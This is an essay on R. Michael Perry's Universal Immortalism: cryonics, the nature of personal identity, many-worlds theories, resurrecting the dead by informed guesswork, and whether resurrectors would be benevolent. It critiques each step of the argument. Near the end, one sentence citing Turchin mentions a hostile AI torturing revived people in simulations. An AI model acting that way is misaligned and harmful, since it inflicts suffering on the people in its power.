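# Universal Immortalism: R. Michael Perry's case for resurrecting everyone who has ever lived

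## R. Michael Perry and the idea of Universal Immortalism

Universal Immortalism is the doctrine that people can and should one day restore everyone who has ever died to endless life, using only natural means. Its author was R. Michael Perry (1947–2026), a computer scientist who worked for nearly four decades at Alcor, an organisation now based in Arizona that stores people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival. Perry (2000) argued for the doctrine in *Forever for All*, a book of more than 500 pages that covers subjects from quantum mechanics to the death penalty.

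The name combines two older ideas. Immortalism is the view that people can and should abolish death through science. Perry credits the writer Alan Harrington with giving the then-rare word its present meaning in his 1969 book *The Immortalist*. Universalism is the religious teaching that everyone, including the wicked, is saved in the end. Perry traces it to Zarathushtra, the Iranian founder of Zoroastrianism, who lived perhaps around 600 BCE and taught that punishment after death would cure evildoers and then stop. He also finds it in Origen, a third-century Christian theologian.

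Earlier immortalists had often hoped for much less. In the 1870s the British explorer Winwood Reade predicted that science would bring an age of immortality, but held that nobody who died before it could return. Perry wanted immortality for everyone, as in religious Universalism, but without relying on God to provide it.

### What the doctrine claims

Perry expects all people to be resurrected, along with every other sentient creature that has existed or ever will exist. He includes evil people because he regards a propensity to evil as a curable illness.

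Perry imagines that the resurrectors will be former humans, far advanced beyond the human level and perhaps including some immortalists of today. They would build a functioning duplicate of the dead person or a "continuer", a later and more developed being who has that person's memories and character. Perry relies on two hypotheses, which he calls the UI assumptions, to explain why a duplicate should count as the original and how anyone could arrive at the right description of a person who left no remains. The first, Unboundedness, is that every possible finite history actually happens somewhere, and the second, Interchangeability, is that sufficiently similar things share identity.

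Perry first expects a cure for ageing, perhaps within decades of his writing, and the revival of people now in cold storage, for which he accepts estimates of 30 to 150 years. Those revivals would probably need mature nanotechnology, the controlled manipulation of matter at the atomic scale. He expects the general resurrection long after these advances and puts no date on it. Readers can therefore test his preliminary forecasts fairly soon, but the general resurrection is too distant for them to check.

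Perry's standard for success is demanding. A functioning individual must have authentic recollections of an earlier self and identify with that self. Living on through one's works, children or reputation does not count, and neither does an essence that passes into a new life without memories of the old one. Immortality then means survival without end. It allows further deaths, provided that each is temporary and ends in a reanimation with memory and self-awareness.

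"Can and should" covers a claim about what is possible and a claim about what is right. Perry often adds a prediction, calling immortality for all who have ever lived attainable and "quite possibly inevitable". He gets from "ought to happen" to "will happen" partly by guessing that some of the far more powerful beings of the future will see that the dead ought to return and will work hard to bring them back. This guess needs its own support, because showing that a resurrection is possible does not show that anyone would choose to do it.

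### Cryonics, and Perry's part in it

Cryonics stores people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. Like chemical preservation, it is a form of biostasis, Perry's general term for halting the decay of a body or brain. In the procedure Perry describes, a team quickly chills the body to near freezing, replaces its fluids with a solution that reduces freezing damage, and cools it to −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Some patients choose to store only their head or brain, reasoning that a technology able to repair a frozen brain could also supply a new body.

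The case for the practice depends on when a person counts as dead. Perry argues that a person is not truly dead while the brain still holds enough of the structure that encodes memory and personality, even if a doctor has signed a death certificate. He illustrates this with a car. If an avalanche flattens the car, a patient and wealthy collector can dig it out and rebuild it, because he can still tell from the wreck what the parts were and where they went. If someone melts the car into an ingot and no blueprints exist, a mechanic can only guess how it was built. It is still an open question, as Perry acknowledges, whether a frozen brain is more like the wreck or the ingot.

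He was more confident about the pace of progress. Writing in 2000, he thought that suspended animation "at some demonstrated, substantial level" might arrive within a decade or two. The wording is loose, but the forecast looks too hopeful for human beings. The Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* (2026) quotes Cristina LePort, a cardiologist who has chosen to be preserved herself, who wrote that no one has ever brought a human being back and that "we are not close". It also reports a survey, published in May 2026, in which more than 330 American physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5 per cent for the chance that preservation could keep enough of the basis of memory and personality to allow revival. This is only opinion, since none of them has seen it done, but the estimate is well above what it would be if most of them had dismissed the idea outright.

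Perry came to cryonics from mathematics and computing. He earned a mathematics degree at the University of Chicago in 1969 and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Colorado in 1984, with a thesis on self-optimising machine intelligence. He worked as a programmer from 1968 until 1987. He joined Alcor as a member in 1984 and began volunteering there in 1987. Alcor dates his hiring to 1989, but in the book Perry counts himself among its employees in January 1988.

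Alcor had frozen the head of Dora Kent, an 83-year-old woman who died at its facility, then in California. The coroner wanted the head for an autopsy, but nobody could locate it, and that month police took Perry and five colleagues away in handcuffs. They were released within hours, and a judge later ruled that the coroner did not need the head to establish the cause of death.

At Alcor, Perry monitored the storage vessels, kept the patient logs and wrote software for the cooling process. He also became the movement's historian, and wrote a column called "For the Record" in *Cryonics* magazine from November 1990 until his death. In *Forever for All* he describes how one early group, the Cryonics Society of California, ran out of money and let nine patients thaw. He counts about a hundred people frozen by 2000, of whom roughly four-fifths were still in storage. Perry defended cryonics while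 knowing its failures in detail, which may help explain why he wanted a doctrine under which even those nine patients were not lost for good.

A vehicle struck Perry on the evening of 14 April 2026, and he died the next morning, aged 78. According to the Cryonics Society, Alcor's response team was standing by and took him to its facility for cryopreservation immediately after his legal death. He had signed up to have only his brain stored. Cannon (2026), in *In Memory of Mike Perry*, recalls talking with him the weekend before about his plan to retire from paid work at Alcor and keep working there as a volunteer.

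### The plan of *Forever for All*

Perry rests his system on three guiding hypotheses:

1. Life is fundamentally good.
2. Death is an imposition on life, and people ought to alleviate and eradicate it.
3. Reason, if it is "rightly inspired", is the proper way to understand the world and to solve every problem that matters.

Everything else in the book, including the UI assumptions, is subordinate to these hypotheses. Perry later sharpens the first so that it concerns the life of each individual sentient being. If only life in general were good, a deathless population in some future century would satisfy the hypothesis without anyone being resurrected. But if each individual's life is good, every death so far is a loss that still needs to be made good. Perry concludes that curing ageing would be a great achievement for those alive at the time, but that anyone who thinks death is a harm must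 also consider the people who have already died.

"Hypothesis" is a slightly odd word for the first two, which are value judgements. Perry describes working hypotheses as principles that people test and then keep, modify or discard as evidence comes in. That fits a claim about physics, such as Unboundedness, at least in principle, but it fits a value judgement less well because it is hard to say what observation would show that life is not fundamentally good. The physics also gives readers who reject the value judgements little reason to change their minds.

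The third hypothesis rules out the supernatural, which Perry defines as anything that science could not explain even in principle, however much human intelligence improved. He also excludes the paranormal, a wider class of claims that might have a scientific explanation but that he considers too doubtful to rely on, such as clairvoyance, visits by aliens, and even a God who turned out to obey natural laws. He sets aside backward time travel as too unlikely to count on. Perry sees that this strictness could be turned against his own proposal, since he accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and grants that his claim is extraordinary. He replies that he is describing what could happen under known physics, not marvels that somebody says have already occurred, but adds that this does not by itself vindicate him.

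The book has eighteen chapters. The early ones cover the history of immortalism and the resistance it meets, then outline the system. The middle ones discuss physics, the two UI assumptions, persons as digital phenomena, nanotechnology, theology, the problem of evil, resurrection and biostasis. Perry calls three of the later chapters the Philosophies of Assurance, Aspiration and Action.

In the Philosophy of Assurance, Perry says that each person can look forward to eternal life and an ultimately happy state, and that nothing of value is ever finally lost, though getting it back may take enormous effort. Under Aspiration, he says that people should want to become more than human: immortal, far wiser, and happy in a meaningful way. He expects exploration, learning and dealings with others to fill their time, and he thinks they will not run out of things to discover. In the Philosophy of Action,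 he says that people should now support research that lengthens life, look after their health, treat one another kindly, and arrange for cryonics or some other form of biostasis.

Perry calls the whole system Yuai, from the initials of Universal Immortalism, which are also those of Unboundedness and Interchangeability. He was pleased to find that the word also sounds like "you-I" and can be built from Japanese syllables for friendship and love. UI is also programmers' shorthand for "user interface", and Perry uses both words as terms in his argument. The User is whatever makes someone the person they are, and it requires only the right information. The Interface is that person's ties to the surrounding world.

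Perry is modest about how much of his case is new or settled. He writes that some of its scientific underpinnings are controversial and "lack anything approaching full verification", and he allows that contrary evidence may turn up or that the uncertainty may never lift. He doesn't claim to have originated the idea that science could conquer death or the idea of resurrection by replica. He notes that Benjamin Franklin speculated in 1780 about the cure of all diseases, including old age, and he acknowledges a large debt to the physicist Frank Tipler for the idea of replicas. He offers a unified system as his own contribution, having found immortalist writing disorganised and too quick to pass over the hard questions.

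### Joining two camps

The material for that structure came from two groups that had taken little notice of each other. In his summary of the book, Perry describes one as placing its hopes in a remote but hyperadvanced future and the other in the nearer prospects of present technology. The first group consists of cosmologically minded thinkers such as Tipler, who expect the dead to be resurrected by means no one now controls. The second consists of people who sign up for cryonics and follow research on ageing because they hope to escape death themselves.

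Perry thinks most cryonicists hold what he calls a "one-chance" philosophy, in which a person whose brain is destroyed will never return. This gives them an urgent reason to act, but it offers no hope for the billions who have already decayed. The cosmologists do offer hope for the dead, but they leave the living with little to do except wait. Perry is one of the few who accept both preservation and resurrection. Robert Ettinger, whose 1964 book *The Prospect of Immortality* did most to launch cryonics, is another, though he expected future science to recover the past in full detail and Perry did not.

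Combining the two positions creates a difficulty that neither has alone. Perry imagines an overweight gourmand who firmly believes in an eventual universal resurrection. Dieting might keep him alive until ageing can be cured, but if he will be resurrected anyway, why give up the food? The same question applies more strongly to cryonics, which costs money and attracts a good deal of ridicule.

Perry's answer depends on the distinction between the User and the Interface. A resurrection in the distant future could restore the User, but that person would enter a strange world with the old ties broken and no guarantee that things would go well at first. Preservation makes the transition more orderly. It also leaves the resurrectors less of the person to reconstruct by guesswork, and Perry conjectures that people with better records will return sooner.

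These are sensible reasons to prefer cryonics, but the rest of Perry's system weakens them. He also holds that any disadvantage a person incurs will shrink with time and the right effort. Over an endless life, then, cryonics gives a person a head start, and the gourmand could reasonably reply that he has for ever to catch up. Perry gave another reason, which does not depend on the size of the head start, in a later talk that the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Mike Perry* summarises. He argued that people who come back early through cryonics can help to resurrect everyone else, and so contribute to the project as well as benefit from it.

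## How a lost person could be restored: copies, many histories and informed guesswork

Someone revived from cold storage would at least arrive with a brain. Most of the dead left none, and a great many left no record at all, so anyone who hopes to restore them has to explain where the missing information would come from. Perry answers with an argument in four steps:

1. A person is a process, something like a program running on the brain, and a finite record can describe that process at any given moment.
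2. A working copy made from such a record is the person (Interchangeability).
3. Every possible person really lives somewhere (Unboundedness).
4. So even a person rebuilt partly by guesswork is someone who lived.

The conclusion more or less follows, but "someone who lived" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because it may mean someone who lived in a different history from ours.

Perry's claim that a finite record could describe a person's body completely is the easiest part of his argument to accept. He bases it on quantum mechanics, which implies that a limited region with limited energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states. A record of the state of a whole body would be extremely long, but it would leave out nothing physical. Perry also believes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, but his argument here doesn't depend on that, since the resurrectors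 could build the copy out of flesh and blood.

### What has to carry over

In considering whether a copy is the same person, Perry questions many people's first thought, that a person lasts only as long as a particular body or brain. In his first example, workers take a prefabricated building apart, store the pieces in a warehouse and later put them back together. Most of us would call it the same building, although for a while no building stood anywhere. His second example is a patient who wakes after many years in a coma. By then the body has replaced nearly all its matter, yet nobody would say that a different person had woken up.

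These cases show that a thing can survive a gap or a change of material. In each case, though, something persists throughout, either the building's pieces in the warehouse or the coma patient's living body. Perry needs a case in which neither the original matter nor a living body persists. He imagines technicians using detailed information about the original person to build a new body years later, with none of the old matter, and he says that this too would be the original person. Readers can accept the building and coma cases and still reject this one.

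His other main case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined advanced technology changing him little by little into an exact copy of the film star Greta Garbo. At every stage there is somebody present who can talk and answer questions. By the end she has all of Garbo's memories and none of Parfit's. Perry thinks it obvious that she is no longer Parfit, and he uses the case to separate two relations between an earlier and a later self:

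- *Psychological connectedness* is the extent to which the later self shares the memories and character of the earlier one.
- *Psychological continuity* is an unbroken series of small mental steps leading from one to the other.

The Garbo copy has continuity with Parfit but almost no connectedness, and Perry says Parfit does not survive. If a lucky accident produced a perfect double of someone long dead, the double would have connectedness but no continuity, and Perry says the dead person would survive. On his view, connectedness is therefore both necessary and sufficient for survival, so a continuer need not have grown out of the earlier person.

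According to Perry, Parfit himself disagreed, as did the philosopher Max More, and both also required continuity. More insisted that the later self must derive causally from the earlier one, partly because otherwise a person's intentions would have no effect on what the later self does. If I resolve today to do something, and a being assembled by chance later does it, my resolve did not influence that being. Perry replies that if I had resolved otherwise, a different continuer somewhere would have matched that resolve, so the match is no accident. But if every possible intention has a matching continuer, and all of them exist whatever I decide, my intention still makes no difference, which seems close to More's original worry.

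If More is right, nobody who died without good preservation can ever come back. Perry openly rejects that conclusion as "completely untenable". Such a consequence is a reason to hope that More is wrong, but it is hardly evidence against his view.

Relying on connectedness alone also makes forgetting a problem. Perry recalls studying the pattern of hair clippings on a barber's floor and forgetting it by the time he left the shop. Taken strictly, his criterion implies that the man in the chair did not survive. He answers that survival requires only the important memories to last, and that over an endless life each person builds up a permanent store of them. This is a sensible answer for trivial memories, but it also means that whether I survive the week depends partly on what a much later version of me still remembers.

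### Two copies at once

If resurrectors can make one copy of a person from a record, they can make two. Both will remember the same life but then lead different ones. They cannot be the same person as each other, so it is unclear how both could be the same person as the original. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that a person survives only as their closest continuer, and that if two continuers are equally close, the person does not survive.

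Perry holds that two copies are one person in two places as long as their conscious experience is exactly alike. They would still be one person if each were told that he had a double and that one of them was wearing a blue hat and the other a red one, as long as neither learned the colour of his own. Once their experiences differ, the person has split into two people, each of whom continues the original.

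Perry has to give up the usual rule that if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. He instead treats identity as something that several people can share. He argues that Nozick's rule has a worse consequence. If many histories are real, everyone is constantly splitting into near-copies that are equally close to the original, so by Nozick's rule nobody would survive from one moment to the next. This is a good reply for anyone who already accepts that many histories are real.

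A more basic disagreement is over whether memory and character could ever be enough. Johnston (2024) argues in *Surviving Death, Again* that a person's survival takes a "further fact" beyond bodily and psychological connections, namely the persistence of an individual "embodied will", a conscious agent able to act on what it values. One of his reasons is moral. If a person is only a chain of connected stages, each life contains many shorter chains with a similar claim to count as persons, and some of these are innocent of what later stages did. Johnston thinks that people could live again in new bodies, but on his view a perfect match of memory and character would not settle whether the same person had come back.

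### A question without an experiment

Perry does not think any experiment will settle whether a copy of you would be you. A good copy would sincerely report being you whether or not it was. *Contrastive Underdetermination Resolution, with Application to Cryonics Revival*, his 2019 paper, argues that rival answers to the question fit exactly the same observations, which philosophers call contrastive underdetermination.

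In his example, tiny robots replace a brain's cells with artificial ones, a cubic centimetre a day for about four years, while the owner is awake and notices nothing. Many people would accept that the owner survives. If technicians instead replaced the whole brain at once under anaesthetic and destroyed the original, some of the same people would say the owner had died. Yet the finished brains might be identical, and no test on them would show who was right. In the book, Perry makes a similar point about sleep. No evidence contradicts the claim that a new person wakes up in your bed each morning, but hardly anyone believes it.

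Observation cannot settle which theory of survival is right, so Perry proposes choosing the one with the best consequences. He chooses the theory that a person survives if no reasonable empirical test can show otherwise. This is a fair method if the question is about how to use the word "person", or about what to value in one's own future. If Johnston is right, however, there is a fact about whether you will wake up, and choosing a theory for its consequences does not change it. Perry's method works only if no such fact exists, and whether one exists is a large part of the disagreement between the two sides. Perry grants that he cannot answer every objection.

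### Does every possible person live somewhere?

Unboundedness, by contrast, is a claim about what exists. Perry counts a history as possible if quantum mechanics gives it a nonzero probability. A history in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo is possible in this sense, but one in which he draws a round square is not.

The visible universe is far too small for all these histories, which Perry shows with a calculation about pictures. Storing every possible black-and-white image of 1,024 by 1,024 dots, with each dot in one of 256 shades, would take a number of bits more than 2.5 million digits long. One estimate of the visible universe's capacity, which Perry takes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, is about 10^122 bits, a number with only 123 digits. The visible universe therefore has no room for all the pictures, let alone all the histories, so the histories must be somewhere else.

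Many-worlds quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, offers one such place. When a photon meets a half-silvered mirror, it may pass through or bounce off, and physicists can predict only the odds. On Everett's view both happen, in branches of reality that then develop separately. The same branching at every quantum event produces an enormous range of histories, with the likelier ones carrying more weight. Perry regards the many-worlds theory as practically a guarantee of Unboundedness. But he acknowledges that competing theories also make correct predictions without multiplying worlds so freely, so the successes of quantum mechanics do not establish that the other branches exist. Even if they do exist, they contain only what could have developed from the universe's actual beginning.

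If space contains infinitely many regions, and each has roughly the same small chance of producing an Earth with a particular history, then that history occurs infinitely often, even without branching. But astronomers can see only a finite region, so they cannot confirm that space is infinite. Even infinite space would also need endless variety, because it could be empty or repetitive beyond some distance.

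Perry also points out that nobody knows of a mechanism that selects which possibilities become real. He adds that life depends on physical constants whose values look lucky, such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, about 1,836, and that this luck is easier to explain if there are many universes with different constants. This is some evidence for other universes, but much weaker evidence that every possible history occurs in one of them.

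In the book, Perry calls many-worlds roughly a toss-up and says that if it is false, Unboundedness might still be a toss-up on other grounds. Together, these odds would give Unboundedness a three in four chance. Perry gives no figure himself and warns that there is little to go on, which seems right, because neither estimate comes from a measurement.

By 2019 Perry could also point to early successes in quantum computing, which many-worlds neatly explains by placing the extra computation in other branches. But these successes don't test many-worlds if other interpretations predict the same output. Perry then adopts Unboundedness by the same best-consequences rule that he applied to copies. The rule is harder to defend here, because he himself thinks that observation may one day bear on whether other histories exist, and the comfort they would bring is no reason to expect a particular answer.

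### Recovering the record or guessing it

The less of a person's record survives, the more the resurrectors would have to guess. Suppose a full record has n bits and k of them survive. Each missing bit can be 0 or 1, so 2^(n−k) candidates remain. If the record had ten bits and seven survived, there would be eight candidates.

Describing a real person would take far more than ten bits. Perry cites Tipler's upper bound of 3×10^45 bits, enough to describe a person down to the quantum level. He thinks smaller figures are more realistic: about 10^25 bits for a molecular description of the brain, perhaps fewer than 10^13 if only the connections between brain cells matter, and 10^18 as a reasonable guess. If the full record is 10^18 bits and 99.9 per cent of it survives, which is a very generous assumption, 10^15 bits are still missing, and the number of candidates for the missing part has about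 300 trillion digits. With Tipler's bound and no surviving record, the number would have about 9×10^44 digits.

Most of these strings of bits would not describe a working brain, and surviving records would make some candidates much more likely than others. Even so, the chance that a guess would match the person who died is almost zero in a single history.

Supporters of quantum archaeology hope to avoid guessing by calculating backwards from present physical traces to the exact state of a dead person's brain, much as Fedorov hoped to do by tracing atoms. Perry doubts that this will work, mainly because quantum uncertainty seems to limit what anyone can learn about the past, but he doesn't call it strictly impossible. In the book he notes that, in principle, the light leaving an event carries a complete record of it, but somebody would have to catch all that light. A telescope with a mirror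 as wide as Pluto's orbit could barely make out objects the size of faces at a thousand light years, and recovering a brain would take far more information than a view of a face.

In his short talk *An Alternative to Quantum Archaeology in Resurrecting the Dead*, Perry proposes what he calls parallel recreation. The resurrectors first gather every surviving trace of the past. In the 2019 paper, he suggests this might take a few centuries once nanotechnology is mature. They then fill the gaps by informed guesswork, choosing at random among the possibilities but giving more weight to the likelier ones.

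Each restored person's memories must be consistent with the records and with the memories of other restored people. If a woman remembers her wedding, her husband should remember it too. Perry calls the resulting population, which shares one consistent past, a "timeline cohort". He estimates that an object the size of a nine-mile-wide asteroid could store the information for everyone who ever lived in one version of history.

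Resurrectors in other histories make different guesses. Perry's example is Thomas Paine, the revolutionary writer who died in 1809. Resurrectors in different universes restore different versions of Paine, so any particular Paine on his deathbed could expect to wake up in one of those universes.

### Would it be the person we lost?

Perry has terms for how well a restored person fits our past, which he illustrates with the Roman poet Lucretius. That Lucretius wrote *De Rerum Natura* is "enontic", because it is in the surviving record. A birthday on 15 May would be "hyperontic", because it fits the record but can't be derived from it. A pet pterodactyl would be "xenontic", because it contradicts what we know. Under Unboundedness, even the Lucretius with the pterodactyl is an authentic person from some other history. But if almost any coherent set of memories belongs to somebody real, a restored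 person's authenticity is little evidence that they are the person who died in our history.

The objection is sharper when it concerns a single death. In Perry's 2019 version, Bob loses his friend Alice. He knew a good deal about her, but far from everything, so he collects the information that survives and guesses the rest. The resulting woman fits everything that anyone knew of Alice. A critic tells Bob that she almost certainly differs from the Alice who died, and at best matches an Alice from some other branch of reality.

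Perry begins his reply with the example of someone who tosses a coin and then, without looking at the result, shakes it up and tosses it again. If there is only one history, the second result has an even chance of matching the lost one. If there are many histories, heads and tails both come up on each toss, so no result is lost across all the histories.

He then applies this to Alice. Before her death there were many Alices, alike in everything that Bob knew and different in the rest. The Bobs in all those histories were exactly alike, so by Interchangeability they were one person. After the restoration every version of Alice exists again, and each is with a Bob. Nothing about any Bob ties him to one Alice rather than another, so Perry concludes that no single Alice was "the one real version" for our history, and that our own past is ambiguous where the information is gone.

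The reply should be judged separately for Alice and for Bob. It succeeds for Alice, who wants to wake up, if both UI assumptions are true and the guesses made in all the histories together cover every version of her. She then wakes beside a Bob who knows exactly what her own Bob knew. This doesn't require the claim about an ambiguous past.

The reply is weaker for Bob, who wants the friend he lost, because the Alice he knew was never ambiguous to herself. Perry writes in his book that if I don't know whether you once had a dog, it is ambiguous for me until you tell me. But you knew all along, and my ignorance did not make your past indefinite. The histories in which the different Alices lived also remain physically different, if only in the light that left them long ago, so "all traces are gone" can only mean that the traces are beyond Bob's reach.

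Perry partly acknowledges this when he suggests that distant civilisations may have recorded parts of our past with their telescopes, and that resurrectors might have to correct small errors later. If such a recording did not match the new Alice, most people would say that Bob had been wrong about her from the start. Perry could say instead that Bob had just split, with different Bobs receiving different recordings. Again, both descriptions fit what anyone would observe.

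To support his reply, Perry cites experiments in which erasing the information about a photon's path seems to leave no fact about which way it went. These experiments work only if nothing in the surroundings has recorded the path. A human life leaves traces throughout its surroundings, so the experiments are poor evidence that Alice's past became indefinite when Bob lost track of it. Bob can accept Perry's reply only if he already agrees that a difference nobody around him can detect is no difference. This assumption extends Interchangeability from persons to entire pasts, and Bob has no way to check it.

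Perry himself seems to have taken this seriously. In the book he compares guessed memories to manufactured relics, which do not impress a historian however convincing they look, and he expects immortals to prefer memories with an unbroken link to the events. In his talk he calls this kind of resurrection a backstop and says he hopes cryonics will make it unnecessary for him.

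## Why everyone should be restored, and whether it would go well

Even if a person rebuilt by guesswork is authentic, somebody still has to decide to rebuild them and then treat them decently. Perry argues that people ought to restore all the dead, and that any beings able to do so would probably be kind. He can't take kindness for granted, because if every possible history happens somewhere, cruel resurrections happen too.

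### Why the dead have a claim

Perry's first hypothesis is that each individual's life is fundamentally good. Because bad things happen, he says this can be true only if people can eventually put wrongs right. He counts death as a wrong, and the only way to put it right is to bring the person back. He adds that a wrong to one individual is a wrong to everyone, so the task falls to all of us.

Most of this argument depends on the claim about putting wrongs right. Many people would say that a woman who lived happily for eighty years had a good life even if she never returns. Perry needs "fundamentally good" to include the repair of every loss, and anyone who accepts that has already accepted most of the conclusion. It is easier to accept the weaker argument that if death harms people, and others could undo the harm with little sacrifice, they have a good reason to do it. That supports the "should"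 in the doctrine without showing that anyone will act on it.

Some critics doubt that endless life would be good. Perry (2004) replied to one of them, George Hart, who held that "life can have meaning only if it must end". In the book, Perry argues that mathematics alone could supply new problems forever, and that a boring world would itself be a problem to solve. He also expects immortals to redesign themselves so that they cannot feel unbearable pain. An endless life could therefore be worth living, though this would depend partly on who is in charge when it begins.

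### The wicked and the animals

Perry expects resurrectors to cure evil people, and he also argues that nobody deserves endless punishment. He thinks of a person as a kind of machine whose behaviour depends on its inputs, its internal states and some chance. In his view, society can still make a criminal repay the damage, reform him and deter others, even if the criminal claims that he is not responsible and should go free. But Perry argues that because causes outside the criminal ultimately made him what he is, he never deserves more suffering than those aims require, and no practical aim could require endless punishment.

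Determinism is a good argument against hell, but a weaker argument that anyone must bring the wicked back, because it undermines the idea of deserving a reward as much as the idea of deserving a punishment. The reason to restore them has to come from the claim that each individual's life is good.

The cure also raises a problem about identity, because a continuer is supposed to keep the person's character, and a cure for cruelty changes it. Perry accepts that someone will have to work out how far such changes can go, and that the power to make them could lead to abuse.

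Perry expects resurrectors to bring back animals and other earlier forms of life as more advanced beings. He doesn't ask anyone to preserve swarms of insects now, because resources are limited and he regards the insects' loss as temporary. If people ever had to destroy dangerous self-copying machines, he would consider reviving any sentient ones later in a benevolent form. He eventually extends restoration even to the characters in our dreams.

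It is hard to see what an insect would gain from this. An insect has few memories and little character to pass on, so a superhuman mind that contained them would come almost entirely from other sources. By Perry's own test, the insect and that mind would be only very weakly connected.

### Self-interest over an endless life

Perry thinks that for an immortal, self-interest and concern for others largely coincide. Any two immortals will meet again and again, so a lasting hatred between them would spoil both their lives. Once technology has met everyone's material needs, people will still want new ideas, and they will get more of them from others who are thriving and friendly. Giving is also pleasurable, so someone who learns to care about others gains another source of happiness.

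This reasoning works best for people who already deal with one another. The dead cannot offer ideas or hold grudges, and an immortal who never revived them would not notice what he had missed. He has a self-interested reason to revive them only if he expects to gain from their company. Perry (2012), in *Christian Atheist Universal Immortalism*, also appealed to enlightened brotherly love, which doesn't depend on getting anything back. But the book's case depends on the argument from self-interest, because it rests on a prediction about how strangers with enormous power would behave.

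### What someone who dies should expect

Before making that prediction, Perry has to say what it means for a good resurrection to be more likely than a bad one when both happen. He begins with a coin toss. Some continuers of the person who tosses the coin see heads and others see tails, and he assumes the two groups have equal weight because the odds are even. When the odds are uneven, he gives the rarer outcome correspondingly less weight.

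Perry then imagines a large group of volunteers who fall asleep at night in similar bedrooms, each with a window. Researchers with very advanced technology record the exact state of every sleeper. Most of the volunteers wake normally, but a freak explosion kills some of them and destroys their remains. Nobody can use the records to rebuild the victims any time soon.

The researchers next survey the distant future, and work out what must be happening in any other universes, to find every later being who remembers taking part. For each one, they note the first hour of experience after falling asleep. They might sort these awakenings by whether the surroundings were light or dark, and perhaps 80 per cent would be light. They can then check whether the continuers of the volunteers who died, whoever made them, wake more often in the light or in the dark. They could sort the awakenings into pleasant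 and frightening ones in the same way.

Nobody could carry out this survey. It is meant to turn the question "what will I experience after I die?" into one about how common different kinds of continuer are. By this reasoning, Perry argues, a man could not ensure that he wakes up rich by buying a lottery ticket and arranging to die painlessly in his sleep unless it wins. He would also have continuers in histories where he lost, died and later returned to life, and these would be far more common than the winners.

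Perry concedes that the proportions might never settle, however long the survey went on. This is a serious problem in an infinite multiverse. If you count the whole numbers in their usual order, the proportion of even numbers approaches a half. If you instead list two odd numbers and then one even number (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), every number still appears exactly once, but the proportion of even numbers approaches a third. The proportions of pleasant and frightening awakenings in an infinite collection also depend on the order of counting.

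Perry suggests counting continuers only up to some very large finite size, but that is only one of many possible orders in which to count them. Many-worlds quantum mechanics would help, because it gives each branch a weight. If the other histories exist only because space is infinite, the weights would have to come from something else. Perry reasonably calls it "highly unnatural" to suppose that the multiverse favours one outcome of a fair coin, but that doesn't settle how to count.

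### Would the resurrectors be kind?

Suppose that the frequencies do make sense. Perry's argument that most awakenings would be good then goes roughly as follows:

1. Deliberate makers produce far more continuers of the dead than accidents do.
2. Beings capable of such work are almost certainly very long-lived.
3. Long-lived beings learn that cooperation serves their interests.
4. Advanced technology makes it cheap for them to help.
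5. They find revived people interesting because of what those people may become.

Perry considers several ways a dead person might be recreated by accident. Random motion might assemble one on an airless planet, but he thinks this is less likely than an avalanche building a house. A more likely accident is that someone is born whose brain happens to develop a dead person's memories. Even this would be rare, and he expects it to happen only during the limited period before a species masters its own biology.

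It seems right that a maker who is trying to build a person will succeed far more often than chance. But the number of people each process produces also depends on how long it continues. In a universe that outlasted all its civilisations, accidents would have unlimited time to produce people after the last deliberate makers were gone. Perry therefore needs civilisations that endure, or many-worlds weights that favour the histories containing them.

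Perry expects humans to live long if things go well, and he infers from this that capable makers would too. This is plausible, since anyone who could rebuild a person could presumably repair an ageing body, but our own species is the only example, and it can't yet do either.

To support the claim about cooperation, Perry cites Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, which studies how self-interested players fare when they meet repeatedly. He concludes from it that, under suitable conditions, the best long-term policy is to be friendly to anyone who has not been unfriendly to you. But those conditions include being able to reward or punish the other player later, and a newly revived human could not punish the being who built her.

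Perry makes two points that could answer this. He says that stronger, benevolent beings would oppose anyone who mistreated the weak, and that the resurrected human would not stay weak. As she and her resurrector both went on living, she would eventually be half as old as the resurrector, then nine-tenths as old, and Perry expects their abilities to even out too. But the benevolent beings could protect her only if they were already more powerful than a cruel resurrector and knew about the mistreatment. And the prospect of her becoming an equal would restrain only a resurrector who intended to let her develop.

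The word "benevolent" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Perry allows that benevolent beings might leave us without help or even make us suffer. He favours the view that no aliens have come to help us because we are alone in our universe, but he allows that kindly aliens might be leaving us to develop by ourselves. He also suggests that if humanity destroyed itself, wise resurrectors of another species might put us through a purgatory that we couldn't tell from hell for a long time.

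Cheap technology helps cruel resurrectors as well as kind ones. The sleep experiment gives weight to every copy, so one sadist with plenty of computing power could affect what a person should expect more than many kind resurrectors who each revived that person once. Perry treats identical copies as one person, but he still counts them separately when he works out this expectation. *You Only Live Twice*, a paper by the life-extension researcher Alexei Turchin about reviving the dead in simulations, lists torture by a hostile AI among the dangers. Perry can reply that sadists would be extremely rare, but he would need to show that they are rare enough to offset how many copies each could make.

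Advanced beings would still need a reason to revive the dead in particular. Perry doubts that they would want humans as pets, or would want to watch them suffer and die. He thinks they would rather see what sort of advanced being each human became. He compares the original human to the Wright Flyer, the first successful aeroplane, which still interests people largely because later aircraft are so much more advanced.

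But the Wright Flyer interests people because it really flew in 1903. A person rebuilt by guesswork could tell the resurrectors nothing about our past beyond what they had already recovered or made up. If they only wanted new minds that would develop in unexpected ways, they could create some from scratch, which Perry describes as resurrection "from a null being". Curiosity is therefore a good reason to revive a well-preserved cryonics patient, but a much weaker one to revive someone from prehistory who left no trace.

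Together, these steps make it plausible that many resurrectors would be kind, but they don't show that kind awakenings outnumber cruel ones across everything that exists, which is what someone facing death would want to know.

### Could misery last for ever?

Perry makes the stronger claim that endless misery has no chance of happening. Unboundedness guarantees only that finite histories occur, and an infinite history can have zero probability even if every finite part of it is possible.

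If a captive has a 1 per cent chance of rescue in each century, the chance that she is still captive after 1,000 centuries is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. But if her captor keeps improving the prison, so that the chance of rescue starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, the chance that she is never rescued is about 98 per cent.

Perry relies on shrinking risks of this kind when he describes how people might avoid death forever. They would keep making themselves harder to kill, so their risk of dying would keep falling. A captor with the same skills could presumably keep reducing the chance of a rescue.

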